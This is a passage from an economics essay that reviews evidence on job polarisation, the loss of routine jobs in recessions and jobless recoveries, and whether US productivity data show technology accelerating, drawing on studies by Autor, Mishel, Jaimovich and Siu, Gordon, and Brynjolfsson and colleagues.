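Across broad groups of occupations, employment in the 2000s looks polarised, since the middle lost share and both ends gained. Mishel and colleagues used the finer method that is standard in this research, ranking several hundred occupations by their 1979 pay and drawing a smoothed line through the changes in employment. Polarisation should produce a U shape, with growth at both ends. For 2000–2007 the line rose only at the bottom and was flat across the middle and the top. Mishel and colleagues concluded that the theory explained the 1990s at best.

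The smoothed lines also fitted the data badly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, they scored 0.21 for the 1980s, 0.17 for the 1990s and 0.04 for 2000–2007. In that last period, an occupation's pay was almost no help in predicting whether it would grow.

Even the growth at the bottom is partly a result of reclassification. Statisticians periodically revise their list of occupations, which moves some workers into a different category although their jobs have not changed. Mishel and colleagues estimate that one such revision, which entered the monthly household survey in 2003, added one percentage point to the share of workers in service jobs outside the police and fire services. The table above uses census data, where the same revision falls between 1990 and 2000. The revision may therefore account for nearly all of the 1.1-point gain in service jobs that the table shows for the 1990s.

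Another problem with Autor and Dorn's figures is that they cover only workers with little education, so the share in service jobs can rise just because that group shrinks. If 60 of 100 workers never went beyond high school and ten of them do service jobs, the share is one in six. If a generation later only 40 stopped at high school and ten of them do service jobs, the share is one in four, though the economy has no more service workers than before. In the household survey, service work rose from 13.7% to 19.8% of the hours of workers with high school or less between 1979 and 2007, but only from 10.5% to 12.6% of everyone's hours. Over the same years, the share of workers with no more than high school fell from 58.4% to 38.9%.

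Autor did not see why a shrinking group of less-educated workers should crowd into service jobs. The arithmetic above is one explanation. It means that service work grew only modestly overall, though that is little comfort to these workers, since people like them used to get jobs as machine operators and clerks and now get jobs as cleaners.

### Jobs and pay

If demand for an occupation rises, its pay should usually rise too. Mishel and colleagues found almost no relationship between changes in occupations' employment and changes in their pay. In each of the three periods from 1979 to 2007, changes in employment accounted for about 1% of the variation in changes in pay. Service workers' pay rose mainly in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat, and fell in the 2000s, when their share grew.

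The 1% figure is less damaging than it looks, because an occupation can grow for two reasons. When people eat out more, restaurants hire and pay goes up. When displaced clerks apply for restaurant work, restaurants also hire, but pay goes down. If both happen, growth and pay can be unrelated even though computers cause much of the change. Autor explains the 2000s this way, though he calls it only a "strong hunch". In his account, the extra demand had the larger effect on pay in the tight labour market of the late 1990s, and the extra applicants had the larger effect in the slack market that followed.

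Mishel and colleagues make a better argument from wage gaps within occupations. Differences between more than 250 detailed occupations account for 17% of the rise in the variance of men's wages between 2000 and 2007, and 10% of the rise for women. The rest arose between people in the same occupation or for reasons such as age and region. A theory about the number of lawyers and shop assistants does not explain why pay diverged among lawyers or among shop assistants.

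Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn went further and questioned whether economists should sort occupations by average pay at all. An occupation such as "manager" covers both the head of a hospital and the person who runs the evening shift at a sandwich shop. In a paper first circulated in 2019, they sorted individual workers into groups by inflation-adjusted hourly pay, keeping the boundaries fixed from 1973 onwards. The middle group shrank, as in other studies, but the top group grew strongly and the bottom group shrank a little, so they did not find polarisation. They also found that low-paid occupations had grown only from about 2002 to 2012, and that the apparent earlier growth came from revisions to the list of occupations.

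Hunt and Nunn's method measures something different from Autor's, because when wages rise generally, people can cross a fixed wage boundary without changing jobs. A nurse who earned just under the line in 1975 and just over it in 2015, for example, has moved into the top group. Their result therefore doesn't show whether clerical jobs were disappearing. It does undermine the claim that the labour market was turning good jobs into bad ones, and their dates make it unlikely that growth in low-paid occupations caused the inequality of the 1980s.

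### The graduates' reversal

The pattern broke most sharply in high-skill jobs. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* that demand for abstract work grew until about 2000 and then fell, while universities kept producing more graduates. Graduates took jobs that had not needed a degree, and the people who had held those jobs moved into lower-skilled work or left the labour force.

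Their explanation is that firms need the most skilled workers while they are installing a new technology. A hospital that puts its records on computers needs analysts, managers and trainers for several years, but only a few people to keep the system running once it works. If American firms did most of their installing before 2000, demand for graduates would have weakened afterwards.

Autor's figures support the first part. Between 1999 and 2012, the share of college-educated workers in abstract occupations fell by more than a percentage point, and the share in manual service occupations rose by 1.5 points. He doubts the explanation because of the pattern of investment. Spending on information equipment and software climbed to almost 5% of GDP in 2000, dropped by a full percentage point in two years, and stood at 3.5% in early 2014. Spending on a technology that had simply matured would level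 off. The sudden drop after five years of rapid growth looks to him like a burst bubble, which would have temporarily cut the demand for skilled workers.

Autor also uses the investment figures to argue against the idea that computers had started to replace professionals. A wave of new automation should have brought a wave of spending on computers and software, which the figures do not show. This counts against Brynjolfsson and McAfee's view that technology was climbing the skill ladder in those years. Another of his findings fits their view better, though it does not establish the cause. Job losses spread to better-paid work. In the 1980s only occupations up to about the 45th percentile of pay were losing share of employment. The boundary rose to about the 55th percentile in the 1990s and to above the 75th after 1999.

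Beaudry, Green and Sand's account is the hardest to reconcile with the view that computers changed only the mix of jobs. It begins with technology's effect on graduates and ends with the least educated out of work, so the change in the mix also changes the number of jobs.

### The replies

Mishel thought Autor had conceded. The Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn’t Present in the United States* welcomed Autor's 2014 paper, presented at the central bankers' conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, and took it to show that jobs had not polarised in the 2000s and that job polarisation need not lead to wage polarisation.

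The second half of that claim is right, and Autor says he and Dorn had made the point before. The first half is partly right. Autor writes that the U shape had come to look like "a downward ramp" in the 2000s because growth at the top had stopped. But he calls the evidence on employment polarisation unambiguous, referring to the whole period since 1979. He also insists that less-educated workers were still moving from routine jobs into manual ones as quickly after 2000 as before. The two sides agree on the figures but differ on whether to use the word "polarisation" for a decade in which the middle shrank and only the bottom grew.

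The Economic Policy Institute's *Job polarization in the 2000s?* argues more broadly that a theory that fails for the 2000s probably doesn't help explain earlier decades either. That doesn't follow, because office software could have reshaped clerical work in the 1980s and 1990s and then had less left to change.

The best reply on pay came from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in a 2022 journal article that Autor describes in his review of the same year. Because people move between occupations, they compared the pay of groups of people rather than of occupations. They divided Americans into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and whether they were born in the country, and calculated how much of each group's work in 1980 consisted of routine tasks that its industries later automated. They then followed the groups' pay until 2016.

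Pay did worse in groups that had lost more of their tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to automation 50% to 70% of the growth in inequality between these groups, and all of the fall in real pay among men who had not finished high school. Most groups still earned more in 2016 than in 1980, and those that earned less consisted almost entirely of people with no more than a high school education.

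They ran the same comparison for 1950–1980 and found no such relationship. This partly answers Schmitt's complaint about timing, because the middle of the job market was shrinking in both periods, but people who did routine work fell behind only in the second.

The 50% to 70% estimate applies only to the gaps between groups, and most inequality is between people with the same education. Chinese imports and the decline of unions also hurt men without degrees who did routine work in 1980. These effects are hard to separate fully from automation, so the upper end of the range may be too high. I would still give this study more weight than any comparison of occupations, because it follows the people who might have been harmed.

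### How much of the claim holds

The first half of Autor and Katz's position, that technology helped reduce the share of middle-skill jobs, has held up well against criticism. Mishel and colleagues, who are among the critics, write that the long shift from blue-collar and clerical work to professional work was mainly due to technology, and they deny only that it made pay unequal. The evidence for growth in low-paid work is weaker, since that growth was small before 2000 and partly a product of new occupational classifications.

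The second half of this view, that total employment did not suffer, has much less support. It is an assumption of the task model, and the comparison of towns in *Untangling Trade and Technology* was too imprecise to confirm it. Autor argues for it mainly from history. The share of Americans with jobs rose over the twentieth century as women took up paid work, and unemployment fluctuated without a lasting increase. That is a good reason to expect that computers would not reduce total employment either, but it cannot show what they did after 2000.

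In almost every period that Autor examined between 1979 and 2007, the number of people employed in each of the four middle-skill groups rose. Their share of employment fell because other occupations grew faster. Between 2007 and 2012, however, the number employed in these four groups fell by between 5% and 15%.

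## Do vanishing routine jobs explain jobless recoveries?

The loss of middle-skill jobs between 2007 and 2012 fits a pattern that the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu traced back to 1990. In *The Trend is the Cycle* (2012), they argued that nearly all the decline in routine jobs happens around recessions, and that recoveries became jobless because those jobs stopped coming back. A journal published a revised version, *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, in 2020. The paper is the strongest academic support for the link Brynjolfsson and McAfee drew between technology and slow hiring, because it identifies which jobs were missing after each recession.

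### Routine jobs since 1967

In their 2018 revision, Jaimovich and Siu followed American employment month by month from July 1967 to December 2017. They sorted occupations by whether the work is mainly mental or physical and whether it follows set procedures.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Sales and office work: secretaries, bank tellers, travel agents | Managerial, professional and technical work: doctors, financial analysts, programmers |
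| Manual | Production, transport, construction and repair: machine operators, mechanics | Services: janitors, bartenders, home care aides |

They then merged the two routine groups because both mostly pay middling wages. Together these groups accounted for 56% of American jobs in 1982 and 42% in 2017. The sorting is coarse because it is based on broad occupations rather than the tasks each person does. A carpenter who restores old houses counts as routine, and so does a salesperson who is skilled at persuading customers.

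Jaimovich and Siu counted jobs per adult, so a group of occupations has to grow as fast as the adult population to stay level. On this measure routine employment changed little until the late 1980s, then fell in steps by about a quarter between 1990 and 2017. It fell 3.5% in the recession of 1990–1991 and another 1.8% over the next two years. After a small rebound, it was flat until 2001, then fell 6.2% in the two years around the end of the 2001 recession. It fell 11.3% in the two years around June 2009.

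They calculate that 88% of the total decline occurred between six months before the start of a recession and six months after its end. These periods make up less than six of the 28 years. In the 2012 draft, which used data to 2011, the figure was 92%.

A concentration of routine job losses in recessions does not prove that employers automate in bursts. Suppose an economy starts with 100 routine jobs and machines eliminate one each year. Ordinary business conditions add one in each of nine good years and eliminate nine in the tenth, a recession. Employment then stays at 100 for nine years and falls to 90 in the recession, even though machines eliminate jobs at a steady pace.

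### Early and recent recoveries

Jaimovich and Siu compared what happened after six recessions. They left out the 1980 recession because another followed too soon for a recovery to show.

| Year the recession ended | Months until employment per adult stopped falling | Months until it was back to its level at the recession's end | Months until output per head regained half its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
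| 1970 | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 1982 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1991 | 17 | 31 | 9 |
| 2001 | 23 | 55 | 3 |
| 2009 | 23 | 76 | 15 |

Jobs per adult began to recover an average of four months after the three early recessions ended and 21 months after the three recent ones. After the recession that ended in 2009, jobs per adult fell for 23 months but payrolls fell for only eight, mainly because hiring did not at first keep up with population growth.

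On average, output took seven months to regain half its loss after the early recessions and nine months after the recent ones. Jaimovich and Siu concluded that output recovers about as quickly as it used to, which would make weak demand an unlikely cause of slow hiring. But this measure makes recoveries from mild recessions look fast, because there is little output to regain. By this measure, the 2001 recession had the fastest recovery of the six, although Labonte and Levine had found that output was then growing at about half its usual pace.

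Routine jobs accounted for most of the job losses in all six recessions. Their share of the fall in employment per adult was 97% in both 1970 and 1975, and 145% in 1982, when growth in other occupations offset part of the loss. In the three later recessions the shares were 89%, 91% and 94%, although only about half of all workers were in routine occupations by then.

After the early recessions, routine employment began to recover within seven months, but after the recent ones it fell by a further 1.8%, 2.8% and 2.3% over two years. A decline of a quarter in 28 years is about 1% a year, so those falls are roughly what two years of the long-run trend would produce, without the rebound that used to follow a recession.

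Differences in schooling do not explain the pattern. Among workers with only a high school diploma, routine employment per adult fell by 3.6%, 4.0% and 13.2% in the three recent recessions, while non-routine employment fell by less than 1% each time.

### The counterfactual

To find out how much the missing rebound mattered, Jaimovich and Siu asked what total employment would have done if routine jobs had recovered as they once did. They built the answer in four steps:

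1. They averaged the path of routine employment over the 24 months after the recessions of 1970, 1975 and 1982. It falls for five months, then rises, and passes its starting level after 11.
2. They stretched or shrank this path so that its fall over the first five months matched the actual fall after each recent recession.
3. For 2009 they had to stretch it, which would also have exaggerated the rebound, so from the twelfth month they used the plain average.
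4. They added the actual number of non-routine jobs.

Suppose a hypothetical economy has 50 routine jobs and 50 other jobs when a recession ends. Two years later it has 48 routine jobs and still 50 others, so total employment has fallen to 98 and the recovery is jobless. If routine jobs had instead grown by 4%, as they might have in the 1970s, total employment would have risen to 102.

| | 1991 | 2001 | 2009 |
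|---|---|---|---|
| Months until employment stopped falling, actual | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| The same, if routine jobs had recovered as before | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Months until employment regained its level at the recession's end, actual | 31 | 55 | 76 |
| The same, if routine jobs had recovered as before | 10 | 10 | 18 |

On these figures, none of the three recoveries would have been jobless. When Jaimovich and Siu instead gave non-routine jobs their old pattern and left routine jobs unchanged, employment showed no clear recovery in any of the three cases. They concede that routine jobs do not fully explain the jobless recovery after 2009, since non-routine employment per adult also fell by 1.8% in the 16 months after the recession ended.

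They repeated the exercise for individual states. In the two years after the 1982 recession, the median state gained 1.56 times as many jobs per adult as it had lost. After 2009, the median state kept losing jobs, and the further loss was a quarter the size of the original one. If routine work had rebounded as it did after 1982, the median state would have gained 1.28 times as many jobs per adult as it had lost.

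### Is "routine" just another word for factories and building sites?

Factories and builders employ many people in routine occupations, and they cut staff heavily in a slump. Foote and Ryan (2014), in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle*, found that middle-skill jobs had long been more sensitive to recessions than other jobs, partly because volatile industries employ so many middle-skill workers. They concluded that a model of these job losses must account for differences between industries and for people who leave the labour force, not only for workers searching for new jobs.

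In an earlier version of their paper, Foote and Ryan found that recessions hit workers of all skill levels at about the same time, and that even highly skilled workers suffered, especially in the last two recessions. They saw no evidence that polarisation caused the recent drop in job-finding rates. That is a problem for Jaimovich and Siu, whose explanation of slow recoveries depends on displaced routine workers taking a long time to find work.

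Jaimovich and Siu give good evidence that manufacturing and construction don't explain most of the pattern. Manufacturing accounts for only 37% of the decline in routine jobs per adult since 1990, and construction for 6%. If manufacturing employment had recovered as it did after earlier recessions, they estimate that total employment after the 1991 recession would have returned to its starting level in 23 months instead of 31, still much slower than the earlier average of ten. Two years after the recessions of 2001 and 2009, it would still have been below its starting level. The same exercise for construction changed almost nothing.

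So the missing jobs were spread across the economy, which fits office software as an explanation better than imports or the housing bust alone.

### What the counterfactual can establish

In their 2012 draft, Jaimovich and Siu wrote that job polarisation accounts for jobless recoveries. In the later article, they wrote more cautiously that slow recoveries in disappearing routine occupations can account for slow recoveries in total employment. This claim identifies where the jobs were missing but leaves the cause open, which is all their analysis can show.

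Routine jobs made up 97% of the losses in 1970 and 1975, when hardly any offices had desktop computers. These jobs rise and fall with spending. If a slow recovery in spending had been the only problem after 2009, most of the missing jobs would still have been routine, and the counterfactual would have looked much the same. A furniture maker who lost his job to Chinese imports, a carpenter who lost his when house building collapsed and a bookkeeper whose firm bought accounting software all appear in the data as routine workers whose jobs did not come back.

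The exercise also counts some people twice. It starts with the non-routine jobs that actually existed and adds the routine jobs that might have returned, but displaced routine workers held some of those non-routine jobs. A bank teller who lost her job in 2009 and became a care aide in 2010 would be counted in both jobs. The double counting could be large, because in related research that Jaimovich and Siu cite in the 2012 draft, most of the decline in routine employment came from workers moving into non-routine occupations. The hypothetical recoveries are therefore somewhat too strong, though nobody has measured by how much.

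The best evidence that more than weak demand was at work is that routine jobs did not return even after unemployment fell. In December 2017 unemployment was about 4%, but routine employment per adult was still 3.9% below its level at the end of the recession in June 2009. Total employment per adult had nevertheless passed its June 2009 level in late 2015, so the loss of routine jobs may have delayed the recovery but did not prevent it.

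### Why employers might automate in a slump

Economists have several reasons to expect firms to reorganise when business is bad. An insurer that closes an office for two weeks to install new software loses fewer sales in a recession than in a boom. Managers who pursued growth in good years focus on costs. Old-fashioned firms go bankrupt, and their customers move to more modern ones. One chief executive in *The Second Machine Age* used the recession to cut office jobs he had long thought unnecessary.

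The 2012 draft included a model of how steady technical change could produce sudden job losses. Suppose a typist produces $22 worth of work an hour, and being out of work is worth $20 an hour to her, counting benefits and the chance of finding another job. Even if typing has a poor future, the job survives because she and her employer have $2 to share. A recession then cuts the value of everyone's work by 15%. The typist now produces $18.70, so the job ends. An analyst whose output falls from $40 to $34 keeps his job.

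When the recession ends, the typist could profitably go back to typing. But new technology has raised the rewards of analytical work, so she looks for a job where she could learn it, and few firms offer such jobs to beginners. Output recovers at once because the analyst is fully productive again, but employment recovers only when the typist finds a job. Without the technical change, she would have looked for typing work and found it sooner.

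Jaimovich and Siu's model shows that their explanation is consistent, but it is not evidence that the explanation is true. They produced the slow recovery by making it expensive for firms to create jobs for people who change occupation. They regarded this expense as a stand-in for real obstacles such as retraining, moving house or searching too long for work that no longer exists. They left the model out of the later version of their paper.

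### What job advertisements asked for

Hershbein and Kahn (2018) give more direct evidence that firms reorganised in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*. They used nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2010 to 2015, which Burning Glass Technologies had gathered from some 40,000 job boards and company websites. They compared 381 metropolitan areas to see whether employers raised their requirements for applicants more where the recession had been worse.

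To measure how hard the recession hit each area, they first predicted the area's job growth from its mix of industries before the recession and each industry's national job growth. If half of a city's jobs are in an industry that shrinks by 10% nationally and half are in one that grows by 2%, they predict a fall of 4%. Their measure was the change in predicted growth between 2006 and 2009. They preferred this to the actual job figures, which also reflect local events such as people moving away.

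Hershbein and Kahn compared an area hit hard by the recession with one hit lightly. Relative to the lightly hit area, job advertisements in the hard-hit area became about five percentage points more likely to ask for a certain level of education or experience, and two to three points more likely to ask for computer skills or for cognitive skills such as research and problem-solving. Most of the gap remained in 2015, when local job markets had become similar again by most measures.

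Five percentage points is modest compared with the national rise in the share of advertisements that asked for some level of education, from 34% in 2007 to 57% in 2010–2015. Hershbein and Kahn did not attribute that rise to the recession, because it could partly come from changes in which firms advertised online and because their method uses only the differences between places.

Rothstein's view that employers were being choosy could also explain the extra requirements. But choosy employers should have relaxed their demands once applicants became scarce, and the firms that had raised their requirements early were the ones that kept them high. Those firms also invested more in equipment and computers, and personal computers spread faster in the hard-hit areas. Together, these findings make a good case that many employers had changed how they worked.

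The results give less support to Jaimovich and Siu's argument about the number of jobs. Production workers in hard-hit areas faced more layoffs, and their employment stayed lower, as the argument predicts. But in clerical and sales jobs there, employers asked for more skills, and pay and employment grew slightly faster than in other areas. The recession seems to have changed office jobs more than it eliminated them, at least in the hardest-hit areas. Hershbein and Kahn suggest that workers who could not meet the new requirements, all displaced at the same time, may still help to explain jobless recoveries.

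### Seventy-one recessions

Jobs polarised in Western Europe too, so if technology makes recoveries jobless, it should do so there as well. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries, including the United States, between 1970 and 2011. Using yearly figures on output and hours worked in 28 industries, they compared the two years following recessions before 1985 with the two years following later ones.

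Across the 17 countries, hours worked grew 0.3 percentage points more slowly in the first year of recoveries after 1985 than in earlier ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Output grew 1.1 points more slowly, so recoveries had become weaker but not more jobless relative to output.

Graetz and Michaels then compared industries. In the United States, hours worked in an industry one standard deviation more routine than average grew two percentage points more slowly in the first year of recoveries after 1985 than in the first year of earlier ones. Across all 17 countries the slowdown was 0.3 points, and the margin of error excludes anything close to the American figure. Industries whose work robots could do did not recover more slowly than before. The one partial exception was industries that had invested heavily in computing and communications equipment, which showed some sign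 of slower job growth in the first year but not in the second.

This is the most serious evidence against a general link between technology and jobless recoveries, but it comes from comparing industries, and polarisation happens mostly within them. If a bank dismisses ten tellers and hires ten analysts, its hours don't change, so the comparison doesn't detect the shift. Graetz and Michaels therefore also looked at workers with a middle level of education and found that their hours had not recovered more slowly since 1985. However, they found no slower recoveries among these workers in routine-intensive industries even in the United States, so this check may not be sensitive enough to detect the pattern anywhere.

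Jaimovich and Siu reached a different result for 14 European countries. They divided the change in employment in the first year after a recession by the number of jobs lost during it. Before 1990, countries on average regained 1.44 times the jobs they had lost. After 1990, they lost a further 0.73 times as many, while the same ratio for output hardly changed. They prefer this ratio because a country that loses 1% of its jobs and regains 1% has recovered just as fully as one that loses and regains 5%. But the ratio becomes very large when the loss is tiny. It is ten for a country that loses 0.1% of its jobs and then gains 1%, and a few such cases can greatly change the average. Their European data also don't break employment down by occupation, so even a real slowdown there would not show that routine jobs were the cause.

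The United States therefore looks unusual, and Graetz and Michaels discuss possible reasons. Longer unemployment benefits may have made American workers slower to accept jobs. American firms may use computers differently. Weaker unions may have made it easier to replace staff during a slump. If so, the same software could cause mass layoffs in Ohio and gradual retirements in Germany, which would fit Brynjolfsson and McAfee's emphasis on institutions. But employment rebounded much faster after the 2020 recession than after the previous three, even though American unions were no stronger and software was far better.

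## Was technology speeding up? The productivity record

Jaimovich and Siu could show which jobs were missing after each recession, but not why. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's explanation was that technological progress was speeding up. If so, and if machines were replacing workers at a growing rate, growth in output per hour should have sped up too.

### What replacement does to output per hour

Suppose ten clerks at an insurance company process $400 worth of claims an hour, or $40 each. New software then lets five of them do all the work. If the other five find no work, the $400 takes five hours of labour instead of ten, and output per hour worked doubles to $80. If they find jobs in cafés and produce $16 an hour each, the ten people produce $480 in ten hours of labour, so output per hour worked rises only to $48.

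Slow productivity growth is therefore compatible with machines pushing people into worse jobs, but much harder to reconcile with machines pushing people out of work altogether, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee needed to explain a slump.

The test can't detect small effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) imagined driverless vehicles cutting the number of Americans who drive for a living from 3.5 million to 1.5 million over ten years. Private employers had 122 million workers at the time. If 120 million could produce the same output, output per hour would be 1.7% higher, or only 0.17 percentage points a year, which would hardly move the national figures. But the book set out to explain a job shortfall several times larger than the two million jobs lost in this example.

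### The record since 1995

The growth rates below come from the annual index in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), a table in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The index covers private businesses outside farming and includes later revisions.

| Years | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | The economy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1995 | 1.6 | A mild recession and a jobless recovery |
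| 1995–2000 | 2.8 | Boom, with plentiful jobs |
| 2000–2004 | 3.5 | A mild recession and a jobless recovery |
| 2004–2007 | 1.7 | Housing boom |
| 2007–2010 | 3.0 | Severe recession |
| 2010–2019 | 1.1 | Long, slow expansion |
| 2019–2024 | 2.2 | Pandemic and recovery |

The early 2000s fit the book's argument well, since output per hour grew faster than in any other period in the table while employers were slow to hire. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised figures, productivity growth rose from 2.2% a year in 1990–2000 to 2.7% in 2000–2007, while growth in hours worked fell from 1.7% to 0.1%. Faster productivity growth could therefore account for about three-tenths of the slowdown in hours, slightly more than the quarter implied by Mishel's older figures.

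People judging at the time whether technology was speeding up saw even stronger productivity growth than current data show. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity growth in 2004* (2005) put it at 4.3% a year for 2001–2004, whereas the current index gives about 3.7%.

Productivity growth then slowed. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, date the change to about 2004, well before the recession. The slowdown was statistically significant in the data for 2004–2007. By their estimate, businesses would have produced 24% more in 2015, about $3 trillion, if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace and people had worked the same hours. Fernald regards the slowdown as a return to normal after an exceptional decade in which firms reorganised around computers. Retailers and their suppliers, for example,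 had used computers to cut stocks, waste and staff, but could not repeat those savings.

Retail and wholesale trade had been among the sectors that gained most from computing, but after 2004 they were reducing the growth of total factor productivity. This is a difficulty for the argument in *Race Against the Machine*, which relies on kiosks and online shops as examples.

Nearly all of the 3.0% growth for 2007–2010 came in 2009 and 2010, after employers had cut hours faster than output fell, so it is weak evidence of a revival. From 2010 to 2014 output per hour grew by 0.6% a year. Brynjolfsson and McAfee published their book in those years, although by their calculation computing had reached the second half of the chessboard in about 2006.

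### Gordon and Cowen: innovation had slowed down

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks people who expect great things from computers rarely look at what earlier inventions did. According to a 2014 article in Prospect, a British magazine, he starts with 1879, when inventors produced a working light bulb, a reliable internal combustion engine and a wireless signal within months of one another. Each changed several parts of life. The engine brought cars, then motorways, then national distribution networks. Electricity brought light, air conditioning and the modern office. Public health also improved greatly in the same period.

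Gordon calls the computer revolution "one-dimensional" by comparison. He puts American productivity growth at 2.36% a year from 1891 to 1972 and 1.59% from 1972 to 2012. Output per hour doubles in about 30 years at the first rate and about 44 at the second. He treats the late-1990s surge as a one-off caused by a collapse in the price of processors and memory and a rush to buy them. He considers the driverless car a minor improvement compared with the car itself, and he accused Brynjolfsson and McAfee of a "haze of incantations" about gadgets.

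Tyler Cowen made a similar case in *The Great Stagnation*. In an example retold by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, his grandmother went from having no electricity or indoor plumbing in the 1910s to owning a stove, a refrigerator and other appliances by the 1950s. The only machine in Cowen's kitchen that she had lacked was a microwave. Cowen argued that slower innovation creates fewer new industries and therefore fewer jobs. He was less gloomy about the future than Gordon and thought emerging technologies would probably end the stagnation.

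The productivity figures from 2004 to 2019 favour Gordon and Cowen over Brynjolfsson and McAfee. But a slowdown in innovation does not by itself explain a shortage of jobs. If output and output per hour both grow one percentage point more slowly, hours worked grow as fast as before. Cowen's explanation works only if new industries raise total spending more than they raise output per hour. That may be true, since a family that wants nothing new might save its money, but the productivity figures can't show it.

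Past productivity growth is also a poor guide to future growth, which weakens Gordon's forecast of continuing slow growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared American productivity growth in successive ten-year periods since 1948 and found that one decade's growth explained less than 1% of the variation in the next decade's. A forecaster extrapolating from the slow 1970s and 1980s would have missed the surge that began in 1995.

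### Looking for the machines in the investment figures

Mishel pointed out that business capital grew about half as fast in the 2000s as before. If robots had taken the jobs, he wrote for the Economic Policy Institute, there was no sign of it.

Revised data support him on the direction of the change and partly on its size. The figures below, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), measure the services that businesses get from the capital they own, adjusted for price changes, so they partly address Bernstein's worry about the falling price of computing.

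| Growth in capital (% a year) | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capital | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Computers and related equipment | 28.6 | 14.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Software | 13.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 10.6 |

Growth in computers halved after 2000, but growth in software slowed by about two-fifths and growth in capital as a whole by a quarter, so Mishel's "half" overstates the slowdown in the years before the recession.

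A defender of the book could reply that the replacement of workers by machines should show up in capital per hour worked, not in capital alone. Capital per hour did grow faster in 2000–2007 than in the 1990s, at 3.4% a year compared with 2.9%. But computers and similar equipment contributed slightly less to productivity growth than before, and software contributed the same. The faster growth came from other kinds of capital, such as buildings, vehicles and ordinary machinery. Capital per hour also rises when employers stop adding hours, whatever their reason.

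Productivity grew even more slowly in factories, where industrial robots are most common. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), manufacturing output per hour grew by 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2019, compared with an average of 2.0% since 1987. Growth would not have been this slow if factories had been replacing workers with robots at an accelerating rate.

AIwire's *Are Robots Really a Threat to Jobs?* reports that Robert Atkinson, Miller's co-author, found that productivity growth fell after the crisis, from 2.6% a year in 2000–2008 to 1.8% in 2008–2012, when it should have risen if robots were holding back hiring. In the revised index, the figures are about 2.5% and 2.1%, a much smaller drop. Atkinson's conclusion still holds, because most of the growth after 2008 came while employers were cutting hours. In 2011 and 2012, when firms were hiring again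 but slowly, output per hour grew by only about 0.3% a year.

### Do the statistics miss free digital goods?

One defense of Brynjolfsson and McAfee is that the slowdown isn't real. Prospect pointed out that people now get many things free that they would pay for, such as web searches, maps and video calls. GDP counts goods and services mostly at the price people pay, so it largely leaves out these benefits.

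Byrne and colleagues accept that the statistics miss a lot. But mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has grown, and it was already large before 2004. Government price indexes, for example, did not include video recorders and mobile phones until a decade or so after they reached the shops, when their prices had fallen by about 80%.

A larger error in measuring computer hardware can distort total growth less if the country makes less hardware. If computers make up 2% of output and statisticians understate their improvement by 10 points a year, total growth is 0.2 points too low. If most of the factories then move abroad and computers fall to 0.5% of output, an error of 12 points understates growth by only 0.06 points. Something like this happened in the United States after 2004. When Byrne and colleagues corrected for hardware, software, online shopping and several other measurement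 problems, their estimate of growth after 2004 rose, but their estimate for 1995–2004 rose by more, so the slowdown in labour productivity became slightly larger.

They dealt with free services differently. Using Facebook mainly takes up people's own time, and economists treat what people do with their own time as production outside the market. Like watching television or playing football with one's children, it can make life better without making any business more efficient. One way to include free services in GDP is to value them at what advertisers pay for them, but this makes almost no difference to growth.

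Byrne and colleagues also found that growth had slowed in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure, including manufacturing, utilities and retailing. Growth slowed in about two-thirds of all industries. The growing share of hard-to-measure services such as health care explained almost none of the slowdown.

The free-goods reply would not help the book much even if it were right. When software does work that a firm used to pay a clerk to do, the firm still sells the result, so statisticians still count it. The exception is when a free product replaces a paid one. A free online encyclopaedia eliminates the sales and staff of a printed one, so jobs disappear and measured output per hour barely changes. This happens, but printed encyclopaedias and similar products were never a large part of the economy. By 2019 Brynjolfsson himself, with Rock and Syverson, had concluded that mismeasurement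 did not explain much of the slowdown.

### Does the payoff come later?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought the best explanation for the slowdown was the lag that *Race Against the Machine* had described, in which firms must reorganise before a general-purpose technology raises their productivity. They added that this lag can last for decades, partly because firms also have to accumulate enough of the new equipment.

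Electric power is their main precedent. At least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after alternating current became practical. Early adopters used electricity only as a cheaper way to drive their existing machines. The large gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the floor around the flow of materials and run assembly lines.

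The gains from computers also came slowly. Companies that install large business software packages usually spend several times as much on training and new procedures as on the hardware and software. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the productivity gains from a firm's computer investment peaked after about seven years. Online shopping made up 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999, despite enormous publicity, and took two decades to hurt ordinary shops.

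Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, added that such reorganisation distorts the statistics. Suppose a hospital's staff do $100 million worth of work a year. For one year, a tenth of them stop treating patients to redesign how the hospital handles its records. The redesign is worth perhaps $10 million, but statisticians count only the $90 million of treatment, so measured productivity drops by 10%. Later, with everyone treating patients again and the new system running, the same staff produce $115 million. Measured productivity rises by 28% from the low point, although the true gain is 15%. Measured growth is too low at first and too high afterwards, and a graph of the error is shaped like a J.

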